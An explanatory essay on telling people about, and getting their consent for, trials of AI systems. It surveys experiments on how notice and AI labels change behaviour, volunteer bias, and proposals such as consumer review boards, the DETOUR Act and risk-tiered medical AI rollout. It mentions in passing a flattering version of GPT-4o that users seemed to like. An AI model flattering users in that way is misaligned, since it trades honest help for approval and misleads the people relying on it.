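Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. They told about half the players that their choices would train an AI system that the players would face in a later session. These players rejected offers of $3 or less more often than players who knew nothing about the training. In a second experiment, some players learned that only strangers would face the AI. They gave up money to teach it fairness just as often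 as players who expected to face it themselves.

People who change their behavior because they know about a trial can keep behaving differently after it ends. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything. Someone who was told about one trial may therefore not behave like an unaware person in the next.

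It isn't clear why people did this. Kool said in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that the players may not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural dislike of unfair offers. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* supports this view. Players in its three experiments rejected unfair offers even though they could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting them.

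These experiments show that notice can change behavior, but they made changing it unusually easy. In every round, players training the AI saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from them. Players also received only 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost them at most ten cents. A person who needs help with a tax form has much more to lose by changing their behavior to train the AI.

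Most people also pay less attention to notices than these players were made to pay. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some players could choose whether to join the training and whether to read about it. Most joined, but most didn't read about it. Those who joined without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. A detailed explanation changed behavior about as much as a brief one. Treiman and colleagues conclude that notice alters the data only when people engage with it. But the players chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. If the conclusion is right, a short notice with a link to more detail would affect most trials very little, partly because few people would follow the link.

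People may also react to AI itself, whether or not there is a trial, but study results differ on how. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made choices that reduced payoffs in five economic games when they knew they were dealing with an AI. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found that people made more economically rational choices in the ultimatum game when they thought their opponent was an AI. In the 2023 experiments, players treated AI and human partners alike. Analysts therefore have no standard way to correct results from people who know AI is involved.

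This matters only if the people who get the notice can change what the trial measures. A woman in the Swedish screening trial couldn't change what her mammogram showed by reading a text message. Ruth Adler's medical notes are already in her file when the agency's letter arrives. Her caseworker is a more likely source of bias, because he or she may read files more carefully than usual, knowing that managers are studying the new system, and catch more of its mistakes. But the caseworker has to know about the pilot in order to use the system, so keeping it secret from Adler wouldn't remove that bias.

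Chatbot users have more influence over the results, since they may start testing a model with riddles if they know it is new. The argument for not telling people is strongest when the trial measures a reaction that telling them would change, as in a study of hidden persuasion.

### What if only volunteers take part?

Suppose the state offers disability claimants an AI assistant to help them fill in the form, and tests it only on people who sign up. One in five claimants does. These people are comfortable with computers, and the assistant raises the share of them who send in a complete form from 60 to 70 percent. The other four-fifths would give up on the assistant after a few minutes, so it wouldn't help them.

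The agency gives the assistant to a random half of the volunteers, finds a gain of 10 points, and rolls it out to everyone. The average gain is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0, or 2 points, so if the assistant is worth its price only for a gain of at least 5 points, the agency has wasted its money. The trial measured the volunteers' gain correctly, because random assignment made the comparison fair, but it couldn't show what would happen to people who never signed up.

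If the people who volunteer would have filled in the form correctly anyway, the trial will instead understate how much the assistant helps everyone else.

Low participation can make a sample badly unrepresentative. Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed patients of a public health system in San Francisco, and only 5 percent of those they invited replied. White people made up 49 percent of the respondents but 22 percent of the hospital's patients. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, but white people still made up 40 percent of the weighted sample.

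An opt-out greatly reduces the problem. Suppose the true gain is 2 points, and the agency includes every claimant except the 3 percent who refuse. The trial will measure a gain of about 1.75 points if the assistant would have helped everyone who left, or about 2.06 if it would have helped none of them. Either figure is close enough to the true gain for the agency to make the right decision.

Accuracy depends on how many people take part, and organizers can sometimes get high participation even when they ask for consent. In the second Nairobi trial, the researchers did this by having assistants explain the study in person. An agency that hides its invitation at the bottom of a web page will get far fewer participants, and it shouldn't attribute the low turnout to asking for consent.

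Volunteer bias also arises only when people can choose whether to take part. Patients in the Medicare pilot can't leave, so telling them about the AI review couldn't have made the group less representative.

### How much does an AI label cost?

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, measured the effect of telling patients that an AI had written to them. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system judged replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and one about a scan that showed a possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers then randomly labeled each reply as written by a human or by AI, or left it unlabeled, regardless of who had written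 it, so they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

People rated the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed, 0.30 points higher than the doctors' replies on a five-point satisfaction scale. An AI label lowered satisfaction by a smaller amount, 0.13 points compared with a human label and 0.09 compared with no label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 78 percent were satisfied, compared with 81 percent of those who saw no label.

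Cavalier and colleagues also asked people to rank five ways of disclosing the AI's role. The most popular, which a third ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The health system is adopting it. The wording is short and reassuring, but a patient could easily take "automated tools" to mean a spell checker. It has the same weakness as Koko's label, which mentioned a bot that users already knew. Organizers who choose the wording that upsets the fewest people may end up with an uninformative notice.

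Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found a somewhat larger effect. They took 20 moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times, and had GPT-4 answer them in the columnist's style. Then they assigned 642 people at random to three groups:

| What people saw | What they chose between | Share of choices in favor of AI |
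|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both answers, correctly labeled | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without labels | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

People seem to become much less opposed to AI advice once they have read some. But the researchers asked the first group whose advice they would prefer and the other groups which answer was more useful, so the wording may explain part of the difference. The comparison between the last two groups is more reliable because only the labels differed, and the AI scored about 7 points lower with labels.

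Neither study found anything as dramatic as Rob Morris's report that Koko's AI-assisted support failed once people knew about it. Still, 7 points can change the result of a close contest. The AI narrowly beat the columnist without labels but narrowly lost with them. A company that wants to know which answer people find more useful, whatever its source, has a good reason to hide the labels while people choose. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, repeat another researcher's warning that people who know they are talking to a language model may be reacting to AI in general rather than to the conversation. They still think consent forms should mention the model, and that researchers who want to conceal it need an ethics committee's explicit approval.

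Satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to quality. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, people were most satisfied with the AI's answers about the heart, but clinicians thought its answers about hormones and metabolism were the most informative and empathetic. OpenAI had the same problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which users seemed to like. A small fall in satisfaction therefore doesn't show that a label has made anyone's care worse.

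### Do people want to be told?

In surveys, most people say that being told about AI in their care matters to them. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 2,021 American adults in the summer of 2023 how true it was that such notice was important. Most answered "very true" and only 5 percent "not at all true," with an average of 3.39 on a four-point scale. An earlier study using the same scale found averages of about 3.1 for notice about the use of people's health records or tissue samples. Older people cared more about notice of AI than younger people did.

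People can want to be told about AI without wanting to refuse it. Of the San Francisco patients, 92 percent wanted to be told when doctors used AI in their care, and about 64 percent said they would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors. The low response rate makes both figures uncertain, though it would not obviously produce this combination.

People who say in a survey that notice is important might feel differently about the twentieth notice in a week. Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, worried that disclosure would overwhelm patients. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of a small group of patients thought it important to hear about every use of AI, but some of those who discussed it further didn't mind not being told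 about its use in appointment scheduling. They did want to know about its use in diagnosis, surgery and the monitoring of their heart devices. One explained that being told would let them know whom to contact if something went wrong.

These surveys asked about AI in general. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, came closer to live trials by asking 157 Americans whether they would join studies in which they would talk to a chatbot. Each person judged 12 invented studies, which differed in seven features:

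- the topic, either medical advice or movie recommendations
- who had developed the chatbot, OpenAI or a federal science agency
- how anonymous the data would be
- how long the researchers would keep it
- whether it would improve or personalize the AI
- who else could use it
- whether the researchers would contact people again about new uses.

People agreed to join 61 percent of the time. Anonymity mattered by far the most, and people were least willing to join when the researchers would link their conversations to their names and email addresses. They were also more reluctant when the researchers could reuse their data without contacting them again. But it made no significant difference whether the researchers promised only to inform them of new uses, let them opt out, or ask permission each time.

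This is some evidence that many people would accept notice alone. But the choices concerned later uses of data, and everyone was considering an invitation to the study itself, so the results don't show that people would accept being put into a trial with only a notice. The participants had also signed up to a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may be more relaxed about research than the average claimant. One of them still wrote that they didn't want to join a study if they couldn't opt out of further uses.

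### Designs that let organizers tell people

Suppose users rate a company's old chatbot at 75 out of 100 and would rate its new one at 80, but any notice about a trial lowers ratings by 3 points. If the company tells only the people who get the new model, it will compare 77 with 75 and miss more than half of the improvement. If it tells both groups, it will compare 77 with 72 and find the full 5 points. This works only if the notice affects both groups equally. If the notice makes people look harder for mistakes, it will lower ratings more for the model that makes more of them.

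The company can also give everyone a general notice without revealing who is in which group. It might write that for the next three months it will sometimes answer with an unreleased model, and that it won't say when. Users then can't treat the new model's answers differently unless they guess which ones they are. Similarly, patients in the second Nairobi trial knew about the AI tool but not whether their own clinician had it. A general notice would also have worked for the comparison of ethical advice, because people can know that some answers come from an AI and still judge each one without a label.

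Even a general notice would spoil some trials. If a company tells staff it is testing savings letters, they may start thinking about their pensions before any letter arrives. Telling people only afterwards avoids this, but they lose the chance to refuse and may be more suspicious next time. They should probably then be able to withdraw their data, but those who do may differ from the rest.

| Design | Bias it removes or reduces | What can still go wrong |
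|---|---|---|
| Notice to every group | A false difference that appears when only one group knows | Everyone may behave differently from people who don't know |
| General notice that doesn't reveal the group | Reactions to being in a particular group | People may guess their group, or behave differently throughout |
| Debriefing afterwards | Changes in behavior during the trial | Nobody can refuse beforehand, and later withdrawals may skew the results |
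| Opt-out instead of opt-in | Most volunteer bias, if few people leave | Those who stay may still behave differently |

Organizers can combine these designs. A hospital could write to every patient, let them opt out, and not tell them which group they are in. This would prevent most volunteer bias and reactions to being in a particular group, but it would not stop patients from behaving differently because they know about the trial.

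Organizers who believe that notice would ruin their trial can check by giving everyone a general notice, then sending a more specific message to a random half on the day those people use the system. If the two halves produce similar results, the extra detail does no harm and the organizers can include it next time. If the results differ, the organizers will know by how much. A company that runs thousands of A/B tests a year can easily use one for this. Organizers could also test the wording of the notice, since some people object to the word "experiment".

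### Is lower satisfaction a reason for silence?

In the Duke results, people were less satisfied with the same words when a label said AI had written them. People who saw no label were about as satisfied as those who saw a label saying a human had written the reply. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that those who saw no label may have assumed a person wrote it. If so, their extra satisfaction comes from a false belief, and a hospital that leaves off the AI label to keep patients more satisfied is taking advantage of their mistake, even if it considers this kinder.

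Patients may also learn something from the label that they can't learn from the text. A woman with a possible tumor may want to know that her doctor has looked at the scan and thought about it, and a well-written reply is worth less to her if nobody has. The Duke researchers expected labels to matter more for serious messages but found no significant difference, though they say their sample may have been too small to detect one. Patients may therefore be reacting to AI in general rather than to the loss of a doctor's attention.

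That reaction could do harm. A patient who distrusts correct advice about a side effect might stop taking a drug she needs. Once a system has a good record, the hospital can reduce this danger by describing the record next to the label. During a trial the system has no such record yet, so a patient who gives its advice less weight is being reasonably careful.

Buyers offer less for a used car when they know it has been in an accident. This shows that they care about accidents, and it doesn't justify a dealer in hiding them. The comparison isn't exact, because an accident may have damaged the car, while the label didn't change the replies at Duke. But people deciding how far to rely on advice can reasonably consider its source, and a system on trial may well have faults that nobody has found.

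Not telling people can also make the trial less useful. If a hospital in California tested unreviewed AI-written messages about patients' health without the label that state law requires, it would measure how patients respond to a service it could not legally offer. Judging by the Duke figures, the hospital would overestimate the share of satisfied patients by about three percentage points.

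## What standards of notice and consent have been proposed?

Organizers can usually tell people about a trial without ruining it, but they must still decide how much to tell them and whether to let them refuse. Most proposals use one or more of four models. Organizers could get each person's consent before using their case in a trial, or give everyone a general notice with an easy way to opt out. They could replace individual notice with independent review, a public register and debriefing. Or they could test only on volunteers.

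### The case for each model

Individual consent is the oldest of these standards. The Nuremberg Code requires it for any experiment on people, and EU law now requires it for some tests of high-risk AI systems. Defenders of individual consent argue that the affected person bears the risk and should therefore decide whether to take it.

The Swedish breast screening trial used a general notice with an opt-out. Perni, Lehmann and Bitterman want hospitals to give notice even when an ethics board has waived consent. Mello, Char and Xu's framework would also have hospitals tell patients about some AI tools without always asking permission. The main attraction of notice is that people who object can leave, and the organizers don't need an answer from everyone else.

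Michelle Meyer, who named the A/B illusion, supports review and debriefing in place of notice for low-risk tests that notice would ruin. A public register would let journalists and advocacy groups see what the reviewers had approved. Few people can judge an AI system's error rate from a notice letter, but a review board can demand the test results and refuse permission. A good board also protects people who would not have read the letter.

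An agency can advertise for volunteers and test only on their cases, rather than seek individual consent from people who have come for something else, such as a disability benefit. OpenAI's promised opt-in phase for some new models follows the volunteer approach. Volunteers don't have to say no to an official who is holding their claim, and they may be quicker to report faults because they know they are testing something new.

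### Calo's consumer subject review boards

The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a version of the review model in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), nine months before Facebook's emotion experiment became public. He objected that a company could experiment on thousands of customers, to profit at their expense, without the review that academics must undergo.

Under Calo's plan, a government department or the industry would first commission a report, modeled on the Belmont Report, on the ethics of consumer research. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees trained in fields such as law and engineering. The committee would follow rules written in advance. It could fast-track projects clearly intended to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how many commercials moviegoers will sit through before they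 demand a refund.

Calo's plan doesn't require companies to tell consumers about the tests, so it lacks the register and the debriefing. It also doesn't create a new enforcer, though Calo suggests that the FTC might promise not to pursue companies whose boards were sufficiently robust and transparent. In Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo says Facebook would have fared better with such a board, because the company would have had set criteria and a record of why it approved the experiment. The board may have helped Facebook's reputation, but a record in the company's files would not have informed its users.

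The fast track also depends on what a company intends. OpenAI presumably meant the flattering version of GPT-4o to benefit its users, so a board might well have fast-tracked that test. Calo expected companies to try to game the system and called the plan "a thought experiment, not a panacea." According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule*, Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome later developed the idea in a paper on data research outside universities.

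### The DETOUR Act

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, a bill from two Democrats and two Republicans, combined requirements for consent, notice and review. It applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. These services could not divide users into groups for certain psychological experiments without each user's express consent. Accepting the general terms of service didn't count as consent, and neither did agreement from anyone under 17, so the services apparently couldn't run these experiments on children at all.

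At least every 90 days, the platform would have to tell users the general purpose of any experiment they were in. It would also have to tell the public about any covered experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. Users who had consented could withdraw later. If the platform discovered that it lacked someone's consent and couldn't get it within two business days, it would have to delete that person's data from the research or, if it couldn't, stop the research.

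A review board would approve, change or reject each experiment. The platform would choose the members and give the FTC their names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would enforce the law and write rules to keep the boards independent. That independence would have been hard to achieve. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023), who sponsored the bill, described the board as "an internal Independent Review Board."

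The bill covered only experiments designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Of the four experiments that caused public outcry, it would have applied only to Facebook's. OkCupid and Koko were much too small to be covered, and the Zurich researchers didn't run a platform. OpenAI is large enough, but it didn't design its test of GPT-4o to change users' emotions.

A narrow trigger for consent makes sense because some tests are too trivial to require it. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* describes Google's comparison of shades of blue for advertising links as one of the best-known examples of A/B testing, and a test like that does not need a consent form. But a trigger based on foreseeable effects would also exempt that test, and it would cover a company that could have predicted emotional harm without intending it.

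The bill has no legal force. ProPublica's *S.2708* shows no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the *DETOUR Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

### The Oxford proposal for medical AI

A proposal from researchers at Oxford and Monash universities scales the safeguards to a tool's risk. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, leave the first decision to the hospital's clinicians and managers. They check that there is a scientific case for the tool, look for practical problems and estimate its risk. They then place it in one of three classes:

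- **Standard use** adds no risk beyond what current practice accepts. Software that drafts discharge summaries is an example. The hospital can introduce it without an ethics committee's approval but must keep monitoring it.
- **Innovative use** departs moderately from current practice, as when a language model judges how urgently emergency patients need care. It requires the committee's approval, human oversight and a trial that compares it with existing care.
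- **Experimental use** departs much further, as when AI selects embryos for fertility treatment. It requires approval and oversight too, but begins with early studies of safety and usefulness.

To estimate risk, the hospital multiplies a harm's probability by its severity, then divides the result by the hospital's confidence in those two estimates. If a harm has a probability of 1 percent and a severity of 50, the risk is 0.5 with full confidence and 1 with a confidence of one-half. This sensibly makes hospitals more cautious when the evidence is poor.

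But Allen and colleagues use the same formula for benefits. A 5 percent chance of a benefit worth 20 counts as 1 when the evidence is solid and 2 when it is weak, so a hospital that followed the formula literally would favor tools with unproven benefits. The hospital should multiply benefits by its confidence instead.

Their main example is Consent-GPT, an imagined chatbot that explains operations to patients and seeks their consent to surgery. They class it as innovative. At first, staff would evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review every consent. Later they might check only the conversations flagged as difficult. Patients could refuse the chatbot and talk to a clinician.

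Patients get this choice only if they deal with the AI directly. A hospital doesn't have to ask patients before introducing administrative tools they never see. The emergency tool doesn't fit either description well, since patients may never interact with it, yet it affects how long they wait. A patient it wrongly sends to the back of the line needs notice more than one chatting with Consent-GPT, who already knows an AI is involved. The proposal also lets the team that wants a tool decide its risk class, which determines whether an ethics committee reviews it.

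### Proposals for language models

Some newer proposals respond to experiments like the one in which Zurich researchers planted AI accounts on Reddit. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare such work with medical studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. They argue that researchers who expose people to bots or false information should seek individual consent where possible, and they reject terms of service as a substitute. Where asking everyone is impractical, they say researchers should get approval from the platform or its moderators, or give clear public notice with a simple opt-out.

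Researchers whose study needs deception would also have to justify it to an oversight board, show that no less harmful method would work, and keep people's exposure as small as possible. Afterwards they should debrief people and let them withdraw their data, where possible. Enforcement would depend on existing ethics boards, which have no authority over most companies and, as Sen and colleagues acknowledge, often lack digital expertise.

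Community approval can help when asking each participant would spoil the test. In another of their examples, University of Minnesota researchers secretly sent flawed code to the Linux project to see whether its reviewers would notice. A project leader could have approved the test in advance and kept the flawed code out of the released software. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the Zurich comments, also recommends considering community consultation, because individual consent may not address harm to a whole forum. It suggests requiring researchers to disclose AI authorship and banning them from impersonating people. Moderators can speak for a forum's rules, but a member may still object to being studied, so Sen and colleagues don't treat group consent as a full replacement for individual consent.

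Another proposal, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), covers changes that AI companies make to models already in use. A company's obligations would depend on the size and kind of change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new safety evaluation, while a smaller measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Companies would also have a fixed period to disclose changes to what surrounds the model, such as its standing instructions, safety filters or the rules that route messages to different models.

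An A/B test would arguably require disclosure because it routes some users' messages to a different model. The public would learn that the company had changed the system, but individual users wouldn't learn whether they had been in the test group. The company would measure its own changes, and enforcement would come through EU rules for general-purpose models. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warn that companies might tune their models to the standard test questions.

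Outsiders currently have trouble checking any of this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies. Seven ran both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version of its model its chatbot was using. Six of the nine had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used to restrict it. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Without that protection, people reading a public notice would have to rely heavily on the companies' own word.

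### Is it too much to ask?

Consent fatigue is a good objection to asking people before every trial. Someone who enters dozens of experiments by visiting a search engine would have to read dozens of forms, and would soon agree to them all unread. The objection is much weaker against asking once, before a trial in which someone could lose their income. For frequent small tests, a standing notice avoids the problem.

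Asking for consent also costs money. If a clerk spent ten minutes explaining the pilot to each of a state's 10,000 disability claimants, the explanations would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year. That is affordable for a system that may influence benefit decisions across a state, but excessive for a test of two reminder letters. Notifying claimants without asking for consent avoids almost all of this cost.

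Testing only on volunteers takes longer, and the delay can hurt people too. Suppose the state needs 2,000 claims to judge its AI recommender. It would have them in two and a half months if nearly everyone were included, but it would need a year if only one claimant in five volunteered. If the system would reduce wrongful refusals from 8 to 6 percent, the delay would leave about 160 more people wrongly refused. Supporters of volunteer testing can answer that the state doesn't yet know whether the system helps, and that it could use some of the waiting time for further tests on old files. Telling people and letting them opt out would avoid almost all of the delay, so delay is a weak objection to notice.

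Review boards require less effort from the public, but members of a company's internal board may damage their own careers if they block a profitable test. Defenders of internal boards reply that employees understand the product and can work quickly, and Calo thinks even an imperfect process would make companies examine their tests more carefully. Outside members with fixed terms would help, as would a public record of the board's decisions. If that record listed only approved tests, readers couldn't tell whether the board ever rejects any.

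Finally, most people don't read notices. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites research showing that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over two decades, and says updates probably go unread too. But a notice can be useful even if few people read it. According to the law professor Peter Swire, whom Calo cites, a much-criticized American disclosure law did little to inform customers but improved financial privacy by making firms take stock of how they used data. A single lawyer who reads a notice can also act for many clients. These are reasons to publish a notice, but they don't justify treating silence as agreement, because someone who never saw the notice hasn't chosen to stay in the test.

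### How the models compare

How well each model protects people depends on six features of a trial.

| Feature of the trial | Individual consent | Notice with opt-out | Review, register and debriefing | Volunteers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output reach the person's case? | Asks even if it doesn't | Can give a shorter notice if it doesn't | Works best if it doesn't | Recruits even if it doesn't |
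| How high are the stakes? | Lets people refuse a serious risk | Keeps in people who missed the notice | Can demand stronger evidence or a second reader | Confines the risk to people who came forward |
| Can the organizers reverse a mistake? | Lets people refuse beforehand | Protects those who read it in time | Debriefing may come too late | Lets people stay away |
| Are the people vulnerable? | Weak if they feel unable to refuse | Weak if they can't read or respond | Doesn't depend on their response | May leave them out, so nobody learns how the system treats them |
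| Is there an alternative? | Requires one | Requires one | Can work without one | Keeps the usual service for everyone else |
| Could the person detect an error unaided? | Tells them to look for one | Tells those who read it | Board must check for them during the trial | Volunteers know to look |

Different models suit vulnerable people and irreversible decisions. A person in distress may agree to anything that seems likely to bring help sooner, so a board that can forbid a bad trial may protect them better than a consent form. But telling people afterwards does them little good if a mistake would be permanent. A trial of an AI system that recommends surgery to frightened patients has both problems, and no single model solves both.

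A warning is more useful to people who can check the answer. A programmer who knows about a test can look for missing steps in a plan. Ruth Adler, the claimant with the injured spine, never sees the recommendation on her file, so she can't look for mistakes unless the agency also tells her what the system concluded.

### Adler's claim under each model

For the A/B test in this table, assume that both versions have already done well in earlier trials.

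| Model | Pilot | A/B test | Shadow deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | The agency asks Adler first, and a caseworker works without the system if she says no | It asks before assigning her claim to a version | It asks before the system reads her file |
| Notice with opt-out | A letter comes with the claim form, and she can choose a caseworker without the system | The letter mentions the comparison, and she can keep the current version | A standing notice lets her withhold her file |
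| Review, register and debriefing | A board sets safeguards, and she learns about the trial afterwards | The board can approve it quickly and require published results | The board checks privacy, and the agency publishes a summary |
| Volunteers only | Her claim stays out unless she signed up | She gets the current version unless she signed up | The system reads only files that people offered |

The models differ most on when Adler should learn of the pilot. Suppose the pilot lasts 90 days, the agency debriefs everyone at the end, and claimants have 60 days to appeal. Anyone whose claim was refused in the first 30 days would learn of the AI system only after their appeal deadline had passed. The agency could prevent this by debriefing each claimant in the decision letter, but Adler would still have had no chance to refuse the system's involvement.

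The choice of standard matters less in the A/B test, because Adler will get an established version either way. Strict consent would require the agency to ask about the comparison even if it could install either version for everyone without asking. Testing only on volunteers would keep her on the current version, which may be the worse one. A board could approve the test without contacting her, while a notice would at least alert her lawyer to the comparison.

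People disagree most about the shadow deployment. Supporters of consent would keep Adler's medical notes out of it until she agreed, because the notes are hers even if the trial can't affect her benefit. Supporters of review would let the system read them without asking her, as long as the agency kept them secure. An opt-out would let her protect her privacy, but her file would be included if she missed the notice. If she opted out, she could also lose the chance for the system to catch a mistake in the decision to refuse her benefit.
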